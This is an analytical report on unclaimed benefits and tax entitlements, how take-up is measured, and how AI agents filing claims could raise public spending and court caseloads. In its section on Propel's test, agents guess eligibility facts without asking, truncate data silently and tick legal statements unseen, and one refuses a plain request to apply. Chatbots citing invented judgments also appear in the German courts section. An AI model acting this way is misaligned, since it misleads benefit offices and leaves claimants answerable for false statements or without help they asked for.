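# Forecasting fiscal and institutional shocks from AI-driven take-up of legal entitlements

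## Unclaimed entitlements and why budgets depend on them

Governments grant many payments, tax reliefs and refunds only to people who apply for them. A good share of the people who qualify never apply, and public budgets and offices have come to rely on this. AI agents, which are systems built on language models that can use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks for people, could look for these entitlements and file the claims. If many of the people who do not claim today start claiming this way, spending will rise without any change in the law. A forecast of the increase depends on how many people are missing out, why they are missing out, and how well they have been counted.

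An entitlement is a payment, relief, refund or compensation that the law grants to anyone who meets set conditions. For example, Pension Credit, a British benefit for poorer pensioners, topped up a single pensioner's income to £201.05 a week in 2023/24. Frey notes in *Modernising access to social protection for the challenges ahead*, a study for the OECD, that some housing and childcare schemes instead have a fixed budget and put eligible people on a waiting list when it runs out. Extra applications to these schemes lengthen the waiting list rather than increasing spending as they would for an entitlement.

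Take-up of an entitlement can be measured in people or in money. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, defines both measures in *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025). Caseload take-up is the number of recipients divided by that number plus the number of entitled people who receive nothing. Expenditure take-up is the amount paid to recipients divided by that amount plus what those entitled people could have claimed.

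Caseload take-up and expenditure take-up can differ considerably. Caseload take-up of Pension Credit was 62 per cent in 2023/24, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). DWP paid out £5.4 billion in Pension Credit that year, according to its *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* (2025), and Age UK's *Pension Credit* put the unclaimed amount at £2.1 billion. Dividing the amount paid by the sum of the two gives expenditure take-up of about 72 per cent. The pensioners who missed out were therefore due, on average, roughly two-thirds of what recipients got.

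Administrative burden means the learning, paperwork and psychological demands of dealing with a public office. In the BBC's *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support*, Deven Ghelani, founder of the British data company Policy in Practice, says a person may manage the form and the evidence once, but may have to do it as many as seven times for different kinds of support, and "people just run out of steam".

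A burden becomes an ordeal when it rations a benefit by discouraging some eligible people from claiming. If two offices have identical rules on who qualifies, but one asks for fresh proof of income every six months and the other every two years, the first will probably pay fewer people. Defenders of ordeals usually argue that people who need the money least give up first, while critics usually object that those who give up may be ill, short of time or unable to follow the form. Trials have tested which of these happens.

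A marginal claimant is someone who claims only because claiming became easier. The BBC reported that Andrea Paterson heard on a radio programme about Attendance Allowance, a benefit for older people who need care, and persuaded her mother to apply on her father's behalf. He qualified for £110 a week under the existing rules.

Economists call it a woodwork effect when publicity or a reform prompts many such people to come forward at once. One occurred in Britain after the government announced in 2024 that it would restrict the Winter Fuel Payment, a heating grant, largely to pensioners on benefits such as Pension Credit. *New claims for Pension Credit in 2025 will eat into the planned savings* (Ghelani, 2025) estimated that the announcement had prompted 57,000 additional claims for Pension Credit.

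### Why eligible people do not claim

The most obvious reason people don't claim is that they don't know they are eligible. DWP research found that many successful Pension Credit claimants learned they were eligible only after applying on the off chance (Flanagan, *Pension credit claims fall*, in the consumer magazine Which?). The Big Issue reports that 1.5 million people used the charity Turn2us's online benefits calculator in the year to July 2025, and that about 60 per cent of them found something they could claim but had not. That share will not hold for the whole population, because people who open a benefits calculator already suspect they are missing something, but it does suggest that a short check turns up money for many people.

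*Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025) lists long forms, unclear guidance and the number of separate bodies that administer support among the barriers to claiming, and notes that people in poor health or with weak digital skills find these hardest to deal with. It treats stigma as a separate barrier. Some people expect officials or neighbours to judge them, and others fear intrusive checks and sanctions, or have heard about someone else's bad experience.

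A small award may not be worth the effort of claiming it. In Britain, the largest numbers of missed claims are for discounts worth £150 to £200 a year on broadband, water and energy, although poor awareness also explains much of that. Of the reasons people don't claim, the effort of applying is the one cheap software affects most directly. If a form takes three minutes instead of an afternoon, applying for £150 may be worthwhile even when the odds of success are poor.

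Fear of error or debt can deter even people who know the rules well. Carer's Allowance pays people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week, provided their earnings stay under a limit. Someone whose pay rises above the limit may have to repay money. Policy in Practice's *Missing out 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the same research, lists complex rules and the risk of overpayment as the deterrents to claiming. It also attributes low take-up of Child Benefit partly to a tax charge on families with a high earner. A family that would repay the whole benefit through the charge gains no cash by claiming, although a parent who is not working and has a young child can still get State Pension credits by doing so.

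It is hard to say how much each cause contributes. DWP's statisticians say that their data cannot explain non-take-up, and they take their list of likely factors from the general literature.

### How statisticians estimate take-up

An office knows whom it pays. It keeps no register of people who could have claimed, so someone has to estimate them.

DWP starts with its own payment records, which give the number of recipients. For the missing people it uses the Family Resources Survey, which in 2023/24 covered just over 16,000 private households, a little over 5,000 of them pensioner households. Analysts link the answers to official records, which they managed for more than 95 per cent of cases, to see who already receives the benefit. The linking matters because people often do not know what they receive: many take their Pension Credit for part of the State Pension. A tax-benefit model then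 applies the legal rules to everybody else in the survey and works out who would qualify and for how much. Anyone who qualifies on paper and receives nothing counts as an entitled non-recipient. The last step is to scale the sample up to the population and compute

take-up = recipients ÷ (recipients + entitled non-recipients).

DWP publishes a range around the result that covers only random sampling error. The range doesn't account for people refusing to take part (the response rate was 32 per cent) or for mistakes in the model. The survey also leaves out care homes.

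Modelled entitlement tends to exceed what a claims office would award. An office asks for bank statements and a tenancy agreement, while the survey relies on what people tell an interviewer and serves many purposes besides testing entitlement. A pensioner who forgets to mention a savings account can look poor enough to qualify. The model can also miss entitlement that an office would grant, for example when a respondent fails to mention a disability benefit. DWP says only that errors can go in either direction.

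Even so, the model's errors tend to inflate the estimated number of families missing out. In an invented example, 1,000 pensioner families receive no Pension Credit, and 100 of them are entitled to it. If the model misjudges 3 per cent of both the entitled and the unentitled, it misses 3 entitled families and wrongly adds 27 others, for a total of 124, which is about a quarter too high. The same pattern will appear wherever the ineligible greatly outnumber the eligible.

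Official records alone do not reliably show who is entitled to a benefit. DWP's *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* uses them to produce local figures, but takes no account of savings or housing costs. DWP warns that the analysis is more likely to class a household wrongly as entitled. A forecast of a surge in claims should allow for some refusals, which take up staff time but add nothing to benefit spending.

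### How much goes unclaimed

The most widely quoted British figure comes from the company Policy in Practice, which estimates that £24.1 billion in benefits and discounts will go unclaimed in Great Britain in 2025/26. For each scheme, it multiplies the number of missed claims by an average award. It bases the number of missed claims on the official take-up rate where one exists and on a proxy where none does.

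| Scheme | Missed claims | Average award a year | Unclaimed, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit (main working-age benefit) | 1,671,000 | £6,669 | 11,148 |
| Council Tax Support (help with local property tax) | 2,571,000 | £1,286 | 3,306 |
| Carer's Allowance | 553,000 | £4,252 | 2,354 |
| Pension Credit | 761,000 | £2,121 | 1,615 |
| Broadband discounts | 7,537,000 | £200 | 1,508 |
| Child Benefit | 742,000 | £1,998 | 1,483 |
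| Housing Benefit (pensioners) | 226,000 | £4,788 | 1,083 |
| Water discounts | 3,847,000 | £194 | 745 |
| Warm Home Discount (energy bills) | 4,812,000 | £150 | 722 |
| Pupil premium and equivalents (money for schools) | 119,478 | £1,280 | 153 |
| Free school meals | 123,000 | £561 | 69 |
| Healthy Start and Best Start Foods | 201,000 | £273 | 55 |
| Free TV licences | 298,000 | £176 | 52 |

The rows add up to £24.3 billion, or the headline £24.1 billion without the pupil premium. About £3 billion of that is discounts on water, broadband and energy bills and free TV licences, most of which would not come out of the benefits budget. That leaves roughly £21 billion in benefits, nearly 7 per cent of the £316.1 billion that the government forecasts for social security spending in 2025/26, according to the BBC.

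Universal Credit makes up almost half the total, and its row has the weakest official evidence. DWP has published no take-up rate for it, because the transfer of claimants from older benefits made one difficult to define, and was still developing a measure in October 2025. The research that the Big Issue reported puts unclaimed Universal Credit at £9.6 billion over twelve months, £1.5 billion less than Policy in Practice does. If the people missing out are due less than existing claimants, as the Pension Credit figures suggest, multiplying their number by existing claimants' average award gives too high a total.

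Official take-up statistics cover only pensioners, through Pension Credit and Housing Benefit. IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out* reports that, in the 2023/24 statistics, take-up of Pension Credit was 62 per cent and up to £2.5 billion went unclaimed, or around £2,600 for each family missing out. That is well above the £1.6 billion in the table. Policy in Practice published before those statistics came out, and its 761,000 missed claims match DWP's count for the year before. One new survey year moved the estimate for a single, well-studied benefit by several hundred million pounds. Safir's *Call for a National Entitlements Take-Up Strategy* (2026), written for an association of retired civil servants, still quoted the 62 per cent figure on 12 November 2026. DWP has since published estimates for 2024/25, and a minister referred MPs to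 them in a written answer of 30 November (UK Parliament, *Pensioners*, 2026).

Both sets of figures leave out some money. The £24.1 billion excludes disability benefits. The Morning Star reported that Policy in Practice, when it published its previous edition, thought the total might be closer to £30 billion with disability benefits and discretionary support included. Nobody has a firm number. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) gives no rate for disability benefits because the caseload was still moving from one agency to another.

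People who already claim benefits can also be missing money. DWP reviewed a sample of 12,900 claims for 2024/25 and estimated that existing claimants could have received £3.7 billion more, 1.3 per cent of benefit spending, had they reported their circumstances accurately. Disability benefits account for more than half of this amount. Often a claimant's condition had got worse and nobody had told the department. The estimate is more reliable than the survey figures because it rests on checked evidence, but the extra money is legally due only once the claimant reports the change. An AI agent that kept a claim up to date would also obtain this money for the claimant.

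Other countries have gaps of similar size. Frey estimates that in any given quarter around 34 per cent of eligible French households do not receive the Revenu de solidarité active, the national minimum income. In the United States, around 20 per cent of eligible families do not receive the Earned Income Tax Credit, the country's largest anti-poverty programme for families with children. Estimation methods differ between countries, so a ranking would mean little.

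The American case is part of the tax system, and tax entitlements need separate treatment from means-tested benefits. A means-tested benefit goes to people whose income, and often savings, fall below a limit, and claimants usually have to prove both. A tax refund returns overpaid tax, and a tax relief lowers the bill of anyone who meets its condition, which can include wealthy people and companies. The Earned Income Tax Credit has an income test like a benefit, but families claim it on a tax return. Frey traces the shortfall to families who file no return and to others who file one without claiming the credit. The £24.1 billion excludes reliefs and refunds, which also appear in the public accounts mainly as lower revenue, so a surge in claims may be slow to attract notice.

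### What a rise in take-up does to a budget

Spending on any entitlement obeys a simple identity:

spending = eligible people × take-up × average award.

Parliament sets the rules that determine the first and third terms. Take-up depends on how people behave, and forecasters mostly assume that this won't change. A forecast that starts from the current number of claimants and adjusts for ageing, unemployment and prices implicitly carries today's non-take-up forward. Sometimes the take-up assumption is explicit. In the Winter Fuel case, DWP budgeted for 95,000 additional Pension Credit claims, and any more or fewer would have changed the savings from the cut.

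A benefit with 1 million eligible people, an average award of £2,000 a year and take-up of 65 per cent would cost £1.3 billion a year. If take-up rose to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, it would cost £1.5 billion. The extra £200 million is an increase of about 15 per cent, because take-up rose by ten percentage points from a base of 65.

That calculation assumes that new claimants get the same average award as existing ones. If they are due £1,300 each, about two-thirds of the existing average, as in the Pension Credit figures, the extra 100,000 people cost £130 million and spending rises by 10 per cent. The average award falls to about £1,907. A forecaster who predicts the number of new claimants exactly can therefore still overestimate the extra cost by about half.

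A successful Pension Credit claim can add costs to several budgets, some of them local, because it opens the way to further help. One recipient told the BBC that it had brought him council tax exemption, free dental treatment, money towards his glasses and a discount on his energy bill. Campaigners point to savings in return. Safir cites an estimate that better take-up among older people could save health and care services close to £1 billion a year, but does not show how it was calculated. Any saving would also reach different budgets from the ones that pay the benefits.

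The complexity of the benefits system saves money, and budget forecasts include that saving. Ghelani, responding to people who think the benefits bill is already too high, said "you can't rely on the system being too complicated to save money". Many would agree with this as a principle, but it is less accurate as a description of how budgets work.

The identity also leaves out the cost of handling claims, which depends on the number of applications, not awards. DWP's *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2026) records 209,735 applications in the year to 22 February 2026. It separately counts the claims that ended in an award and those that did not, all of which staff had to handle.

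## AI agents that fill in benefit applications

Software that looks for entitlements and files claims existed before AI agents. In 2015 the American company Intuit added Benefit Assist to TurboTax, its tax preparation software. The feature estimated whether a user qualified for SNAP, the food stamp programme that the states run with federal money, and then sent the state an application. Intuit offered it to 30 million people.

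### The TurboTax applications of 2015

Someone who has just done a tax return has already entered their income and family members, which is much of the information a SNAP application requires. Intuit reused those answers. It filled in the current version of each state's paper form and had the user sign with a mouse or finger, according to the US Department of Agriculture's memo *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015). Propel, which has an app for SNAP recipients, adds in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* that Intuit faxed the forms to the states and named itself as the applicant's authorised representative, a role that lets someone deal with the benefit office on the applicant's behalf.

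Some of the faxes contained nothing but symbols. Others came without the instructions page or the voter registration form, and several states asked whether they had to accept them. USDA replied that a name, an address and a signature made an application valid and started the processing clock. It also said it had no legal power to make Intuit change or stop the service.

North Carolina kept the most detailed record of the effect. The state's Department of Health and Human Services (NCDHHS) dated the start of the influx to 9 January 2015. Its *Social Services Monthly Updates* (2016) reports that counties received over 12,000 faxed applications in 2015. Intuit stopped sending applications on 30 January, so if nearly all of them came before then, the counties were getting about 4,000 a week. In *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), a letter to county directors, NCDHHS warned that TurboTax appeared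 to be showing users the wrong benefit amounts. Some households that already received SNAP were applying again, hoping to get the amount TurboTax had shown them. On 18 February NCDHHS told the counties that it knew the faxes had raised their administrative costs, and began collecting figures on the extra work.

Intuit described the halt as a pause for maintenance and refinement. By 6 February it had restarted the tool in North Carolina without telling the state, this time sending users to the state's own website. When Intuit asked a year later to resume faxing, North Carolina refused. Intuit then announced that Benefit Assist would end on 2 May 2016, and in October it released the code for anyone to use. The North Carolina records count applications but not awards, so they are better evidence about workload than about take-up.

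The rule that allowed the faxed applications still applies. In California, where SNAP is called CalFresh, the current form from Orange County Social Services Agency (2026) states that the process begins when the county has the applicant's name, address and signature. The rule protects people in urgent need by fixing their place in the queue before they have found all their papers. It also lets software start an application in seconds, leaving the county office to collect the remaining information.

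### Propel's test of two agents

In 2026, Propel tried two modern counterparts of Benefit Assist, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, on the official application sites of California and Florida. Staff used new accounts on the most expensive plans, turned off memory and personalisation, and asked for help in plain words. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes the results.

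The first request was a single sentence asking the agent to apply for food stamps. The second request described an invented applicant, Jane Smith, who lived alone, had no income, paid $1,000 a month in rent out of savings and had $5,000 in her bank account. It told the agent to fill in the form but not submit it.

| Step | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the one-sentence request | Started at once, then paused to ask about signing in | Refused to apply, but agreed to help fill in the form |
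| Find the right site and programme | Succeeded | Succeeded, but kept misidentifying the site it was on |
| Enter the address | Worked out the missing zip code and asked about the flat number | Worked out the zip code, but froze the Florida page while trying to work a drop-down menu |
| Enter a phone number with one digit too many | Cut it to ten digits without comment | Identified the error, then cut it to ten digits without asking |
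| Enter marital status | Correct | Contradicted the information it had |
| Give a Social Security number, which the prompt left out | Wrote that the applicant had none and would supply it later | Wrote that the applicant had applied for one |
| Confirm having read the legal statement | Ticked the box | Ticked the box |
| Upload a bank statement | Succeeded, without checking it | Failed, but pointed out that the balance differed from the one on the form |

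Neither agent completed the full application within an hour without human help. Claude could not use the drop-down menu for choosing a state or upload documents. ChatGPT was slow, clicked in the wrong places and got stuck in loops until staff redirected it.

When information was missing, both agents guessed a likely answer, even on questions that affect eligibility and the size of the award. These guesses matter more than the delay. An office with a wrong phone number may be unable to reach the applicant, and a caseworker could need some time to correct a false statement about a Social Security number. Staff would have to handle these errors on an application that looked complete.

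Propel called the exercise exploratory and didn't present it as a reproducible evaluation. It involved one invented applicant with very simple circumstances, and nobody submitted anything. An application for a family with irregular wages and shared custody of a child would have been harder. But a more careful request that told the agent to ask before guessing might have produced a better result.

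### What newer models can do

Models have improved since then, though the clearest evidence concerns advice, not form-filling. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can guide someone through SNAP. One AI model plays a claimant, asking a question and answering the tested model's follow-up questions. Another grades the advice against about seven points per question, drawn up by SNAP experts. When Vals AI first published results in June, the best model satisfied 68.1 per cent of the points. By 12 October the best model was Claude Opus 5, with 76.93 per cent.

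Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63 per cent, below the company's older GPT 5.5. Cheap models do fairly well. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.94 per cent at 8 cents a test, compared with $3.95 for the top-scoring model. The grading model agreed with human experts about four times in five, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better.

In the June study, letting models ask the claimant questions raised the average score by 24.5 percentage points, while letting them search the web added only 4.5. Models consistently struggled when the answer depended on how a particular state or county office works. Vals AI blames this mainly on the offices' internal procedures, which are often not public, so a better model alone will not fix the problem.

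Websites can also hinder agents. *RADAR*, a World Bank study by Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), compared how well chatbots described public services in 166 countries with how well agents could reach an official service online, usually an application for a birth certificate. The chatbots scored higher than the agents in every country. The two scores use different criteria, so the size of the gap means little, but some of the causes are clear, such as controls that block automated visitors and pages that software struggles to read. When a site stops an agent, the user may learn only that the task did not finish.

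Better models should mostly fix the problems with drop-down menus and stray clicks that made agents fail in Propel's test. They may not stop agents from guessing, because that depends partly on how the company selling the agent tells it to behave. A more capable agent that still guessed would produce wrong applications faster.

### Which burdens an agent can lift

Agents probably do most to reduce the burden of learning about a benefit. Older models sometimes made it worse. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* describes early answers that would have discouraged people with modest savings from applying, even though in 37 states and the District of Columbia the rules gave most of them no reason to be put off. Models from late 2024 and 2025 gave much more useful answers. An agent could also mention an entitlement to someone who had asked about something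 else, such as a rent increase, and so reach people who don't know that they qualify.

Benefit Assist targeted paperwork, which continues after the first application. Recipients have to report changes and renew their claims, and some lose money they are still due because they miss a deadline. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a tool for Californians who have lost benefits this way. California reinstates benefits if a recipient files the half-yearly report up to a month late, and its website accepts the late form, so a recipient who finds the problem quickly may be able to restore the payments by filing online. An agent that tracked the deadlines could prevent the interruption.

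The psychological burden is harder to judge. A chatbot spares people from explaining their finances to a stranger and is available at night, but it does not reduce the shame some people feel at receiving a benefit at all. It could also add to the fear of debt, since a claimant who signs a form containing an agent's guess may later have to repay money. In the June results, models did worst on questions about overpayments and fraud, meeting 41.5 per cent of the points, although the test had only six such questions.

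Some steps remain however good the agent is:

- **Interviews.** SNAP offices interview applicants. An agent can explain what to expect and which papers to have ready. Propel treats the idea of a voice agent taking part as an unsettled question.
- **Identity checks.** The office needs to know that the claim belongs to a real person, who may have to show a document or answer questions.
- **Missing documents.** An agent can find a payslip in someone's email, but not one that the employer never issued.
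- **The legal signature.** The applicant answers for what the form says. In California an authorised representative must be at least 18 years old, which rules out software.

Steps other than the form will keep some eligible people from claiming, even if filling in the form takes no effort. A person can help applicants through these steps, and a trial in Pennsylvania tested this kind of help, but an agent may not have the same effect.

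Propel has used the question of liability to propose a limit on what agents should do. Outreach workers explain programmes and help with forms, but take on no legal liability. Tax preparers answer for what they submit, and authorised representatives take the applicant's place. Because an AI agent cannot bear liability under current American law, Propel would treat it like an outreach worker. Its draft Benefits Navigation Agent Standard has four principles:

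1. Applications should show that an AI helped to prepare them.
2. An agent should not sign, or tick a legal statement, unless the user has seen the full text.
3. Users should keep control of their own accounts and be able to withdraw the agent's access.
4. Users should get to review any answer that could affect whether they qualify or how much they receive.

Both agents in Propel's own test broke the second principle. The standard is voluntary and Propel is still looking for partners, so for now agents' behaviour depends on the companies that make them. States have more reason to care about a wave of low-quality applications than they did in 2015, because the 2025 federal budget law, H.R.1, raises their share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50 to 75 per cent.

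### Whether people catch the mistakes

The fourth principle relies on users noticing errors. Most people will spot a missing digit in their own phone number, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent has misapplied a rule about deductions. An experiment with trained caseworkers suggests how often such mistakes would get through.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California, based on errors that government auditors commonly find. Two experts confirmed each answer. Between May and July 2025 the researchers gave 45-question tests to 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who had four years' experience on average. A control group of 31 had no chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote these suggestions in advance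 and varied their accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

The caseworkers who worked alone answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. A chatbot that was right 53 to 73 per cent of the time raised that by 8 percentage points, and one that was right at least 96 per cent of the time raised it by 27. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80 per cent, further improvements helped the caseworkers less and less. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions still got just 65 per cent right, because they often rejected them.

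On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot, correct suggestions raised accuracy from 38 to 73 per cent, while wrong ones lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

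These were favourable conditions, since nobody had to write a prompt and every question had a fixed list of answers. A real chatbot built for Los Angeles caseworkers scored 85 per cent on a sample of the multiple-choice questions but 76 per cent when it had to answer the same questions in its own words. Gosciak and colleagues measured answers on a test and did not follow clients to see whether they received benefits. Still, if experienced caseworkers cannot tell good advice from bad, most claimants probably can't either. For a forecast, this means some of the applications agents prepare will contain errors that only the benefit office will catch.

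Government caseworkers are getting similar tools. In May, Code for America (2026), a non-profit that works on public services, announced that it was developing Claude-based software with Anthropic for the staff who administer SNAP. Faster processing could offset some of the extra work that claimants' agents create.

### How many people use AI to deal with government

About 1 per cent of requests to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, concern dealings with government. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, classified 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026 and compared the topics with how Americans spend their time. Government services and civic obligations came up almost twenty times as often as their share of people's time would predict. Nearly half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government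 matters took place outside office hours.

A small share of requests can come from a large share of people. If a typical user made 50 requests a month, 1 per cent would be one request about government every two months, and a person who claims a benefit once may need to ask only once. Benefits are a minority of government requests. In Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, licences, fines, fees and taxes account for 40.1 per cent of government and civic use, and civic obligations and participation for another 26 per cent. That leaves about a third for benefits and all other services, although some of the tax questions will be about credits and refunds.

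Jordan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 21 per cent of Australians said they had used generative AI to find information about government services, which is a much smaller step than having an agent file a claim. Propel estimates that more than 10 million Americans have access to an agent that can use a browser, but access is weak evidence that they use it for benefits. Officials already attribute some increases in claims and appeals to AI, which is a more direct sign that people are starting to use it for paperwork as well as questions.

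None of these figures shows how many people on low incomes use AI this way, though they matter most to a benefits forecast. The closest evidence suggests they use it less. Iscenko and colleagues found that AI use at work is over 2.5 per cent more intensive in occupations with 1 per cent higher median pay. This is weak evidence about pensioners or people without a job, because it covers only use at work. Price may also be a barrier, since Propel used top-tier accounts and Vals AI notes that many of the best models are not free. The strong scores of some very cheap models suggest that this barrier will shrink.

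Someone other than the claimant can also use the agent. A son or daughter could do for a parent what Andrea Paterson did for her father, even if the parent has never used an AI agent, and a charity could do the same for a few hundred clients.

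## Rising claims and appeals that officials attribute to AI

Judges, benefit officials and planning offices in several countries say that AI has already changed what people send them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects such reports. It uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, and the surge substantially strains the service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now search the web, so the term also covers objections that a chatbot drafts and a person submits.

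A forecast depends on whether requests become more numerous or more complex, because extra claims can raise benefit spending, while longer ones mainly take up staff time.

### Eighty-four reported surges

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to freedom of information. For each country and area, a language model with web search proposed services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. Further model calls looked for evidence on each one and criticised it, for up to five rounds, and a human reviewer made the final decision. A service entered the dataset only if it met three criteria:

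1. AI could plausibly make the request cheaper to submit, for example by writing a complaint that people can send online.
2. Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 countries met the criteria, fewer than 4 per cent of the candidates. The third criterion excluded the most. The 4 per cent figure is not an estimate of how common flooding is, because an excluded service may still have had a surge that nobody publicly attributed to AI.

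Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In the other 26, only outside sources such as newspapers and professional journals did. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for 10, and benefits and social protection for 9.

Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. In 34 services, requests became longer or more complicated but not more numerous, and in only 8 did they become more numerous without becoming longer or more complicated. The dataset therefore mostly provides evidence about reading time, and much less about additional people coming forward, which would raise take-up.

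In 87 per cent of cases, people used a language model to write text and did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, which fits the trouble that Propel's two agents had with benefit forms. But the study's method would probably miss such agents, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a ten-page letter, while a form filled in by an agent looks much like one filled in by a person.

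The more serious cases include German social court suits and objections to Dutch property valuations. Schmitz and colleagues observe that in these services, a successful request brings the person who makes it a significant sum or creates a lot of work for the office, and that until recently the difficulty of writing requests limited their number. They therefore expect tax administration and courts to be especially exposed. They judge the strain moderate so far, and governments have mostly responded with small steps such as guidance on using AI.

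The researchers acknowledge that their design supports no causal or quantitative claim about AI's effect. Only 25 cases in the dataset have figures on volume over time, and some of the series they plot began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The search collected only positive cases, so it offers no comparison with similar services that AI did not affect. No second person independently coded the cases, and the researchers used English prompts for every country.

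They argue that anyone who doubts AI's role has to explain why so many officials, in different countries and services, made the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it looks, because officials read the same news, and AI is a convenient explanation for an understaffed office. But officials also see the requests themselves, and a letter that cites an invented judgment is fairly direct evidence of AI use. The dataset provides good evidence that AI has changed what people send, but little evidence of how many extra requests it has caused.

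### The German social courts

German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and public health insurance, are unusually easy to use. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) notes that cases rarely cost the claimant anything and that claimants do not need a lawyer. Writing a legal argument was one of the few remaining obstacles, and a chatbot can now do that for them.

Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. But *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, gives 55 per cent as the rise only in urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia. These applications ask the court for a provisional order while the main dispute continues. Ordinary suits, which are far more common, rose by 9.3 per cent, according to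 *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026), a table from the state's justice ministry.

Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) gives the number of urgent applications to the social courts in earlier years. A 55 per cent rise from the 2024 figure would mean about 7,600 applications in 2025.

| Year | Ordinary suits, North Rhine-Westphalia | Urgent applications |
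|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80,052 | 8,569 |
| 2018 | 89,384 | 7,431 |
| 2021 | 72,388 | 5,224 |
| 2024 | 60,671 | 4,888 |
| 2025 | 66,308 | about 7,600 |

The state's total caseload rose by about 13 per cent, not 55, and from a very low level. There were fewer ordinary suits in 2025 than in any year from 2014 to 2021, and urgent applications only returned to their 2017 and 2018 levels. VdK (2026), a large German welfare association, counts 182,099 fewer new cases nationally in 2024 than in 2010. Suits in North Rhine-Westphalia also rose by 15 per cent in 2018, before chatbots could draft useful text. VdK attributes the national rise at that time to billing disputes between hospitals and health insurers.

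New cases also rose in other states in 2025. They rose by 15.6 per cent in Berlin and about 9 per cent in Brandenburg, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026), although Berlin's numbers had already been rising for some time. Medienservice Sachsen, the Saxon government's press service, reported a rise of 8.2 per cent in Saxony, and Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) reported almost 20 per cent in Hesse. A survey by a German judges' magazine, reported in the Walsroder Zeitung, found that ordinary suits rose by 10 per cent and urgent applications by 47 per cent. Any explanation therefore has to account for both the sharp rise in urgent applications and the moderate rise in other cases.

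In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president writes that much points to AI as a major cause of the rise in urgent applications from 705 to 1,080. Many came from people without a lawyer, who used free chatbots because they faced a language barrier or could not find a specialist. Judges there regularly find arguments that rest on invented laws or judgments.

The jump was concentrated in disputes about basic support. Urgent applications about Bürgergeld, the main benefit for people looking for work, rose by 45 per cent, while ordinary suits about it rose by 1 per cent. If offices had made more bad decisions, both should have gone up. The gap fits the judges' association's account that chatbots sometimes recommend an urgent application to people who have not yet applied to the benefit office. The association says chatbots also often fail to mention that a person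 must register as unemployed before unemployment benefit can be paid. But the gap could also mean that people needed money more urgently, since an urgent case in Duisburg takes under two months on average and an ordinary suit almost fourteen.

The timing casts doubt on the AI explanation. The increase in Duisburg began in the second half of 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, so either many more people started using chatbots for claims and appeals around then or something else changed. One other change was in a regional authority's practice on paying for assistants for disabled children in nurseries, and most of the resulting disputes were urgent applications.

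The rise has since accelerated. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) reports that, in disputes with the offices that run Bürgergeld, formal objections from January to July 2026 were 31 per cent higher than a year earlier, suits 19 per cent higher and urgent applications 125 per cent higher. Urgent applications rose in all 16 states and more than doubled in 12. ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) reports that they also more than doubled at a court in northern Germany, and links this to AI. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026) puts the rise in Baden-Württemberg at almost 60 per cent.

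The campaigners and lawyers whom Sell quotes attribute the same numbers to growing hardship and harsher decisions by the offices, rather than to AI. They also complain that claimants can hardly find a lawyer. Under the state's legal advice scheme, a lawyer earns 42 euros for a consultation, so few want the work. Germany also replaced Bürgergeld with a stricter benefit in 2026, and taz, a national newspaper, reported on a father who no longer gets any money for his children as a result. That change cannot explain the 2025 numbers, but it may have added to the later increase. The shortage of lawyers is compatible with the AI explanation, because it is one of the reasons people turn to a chatbot.

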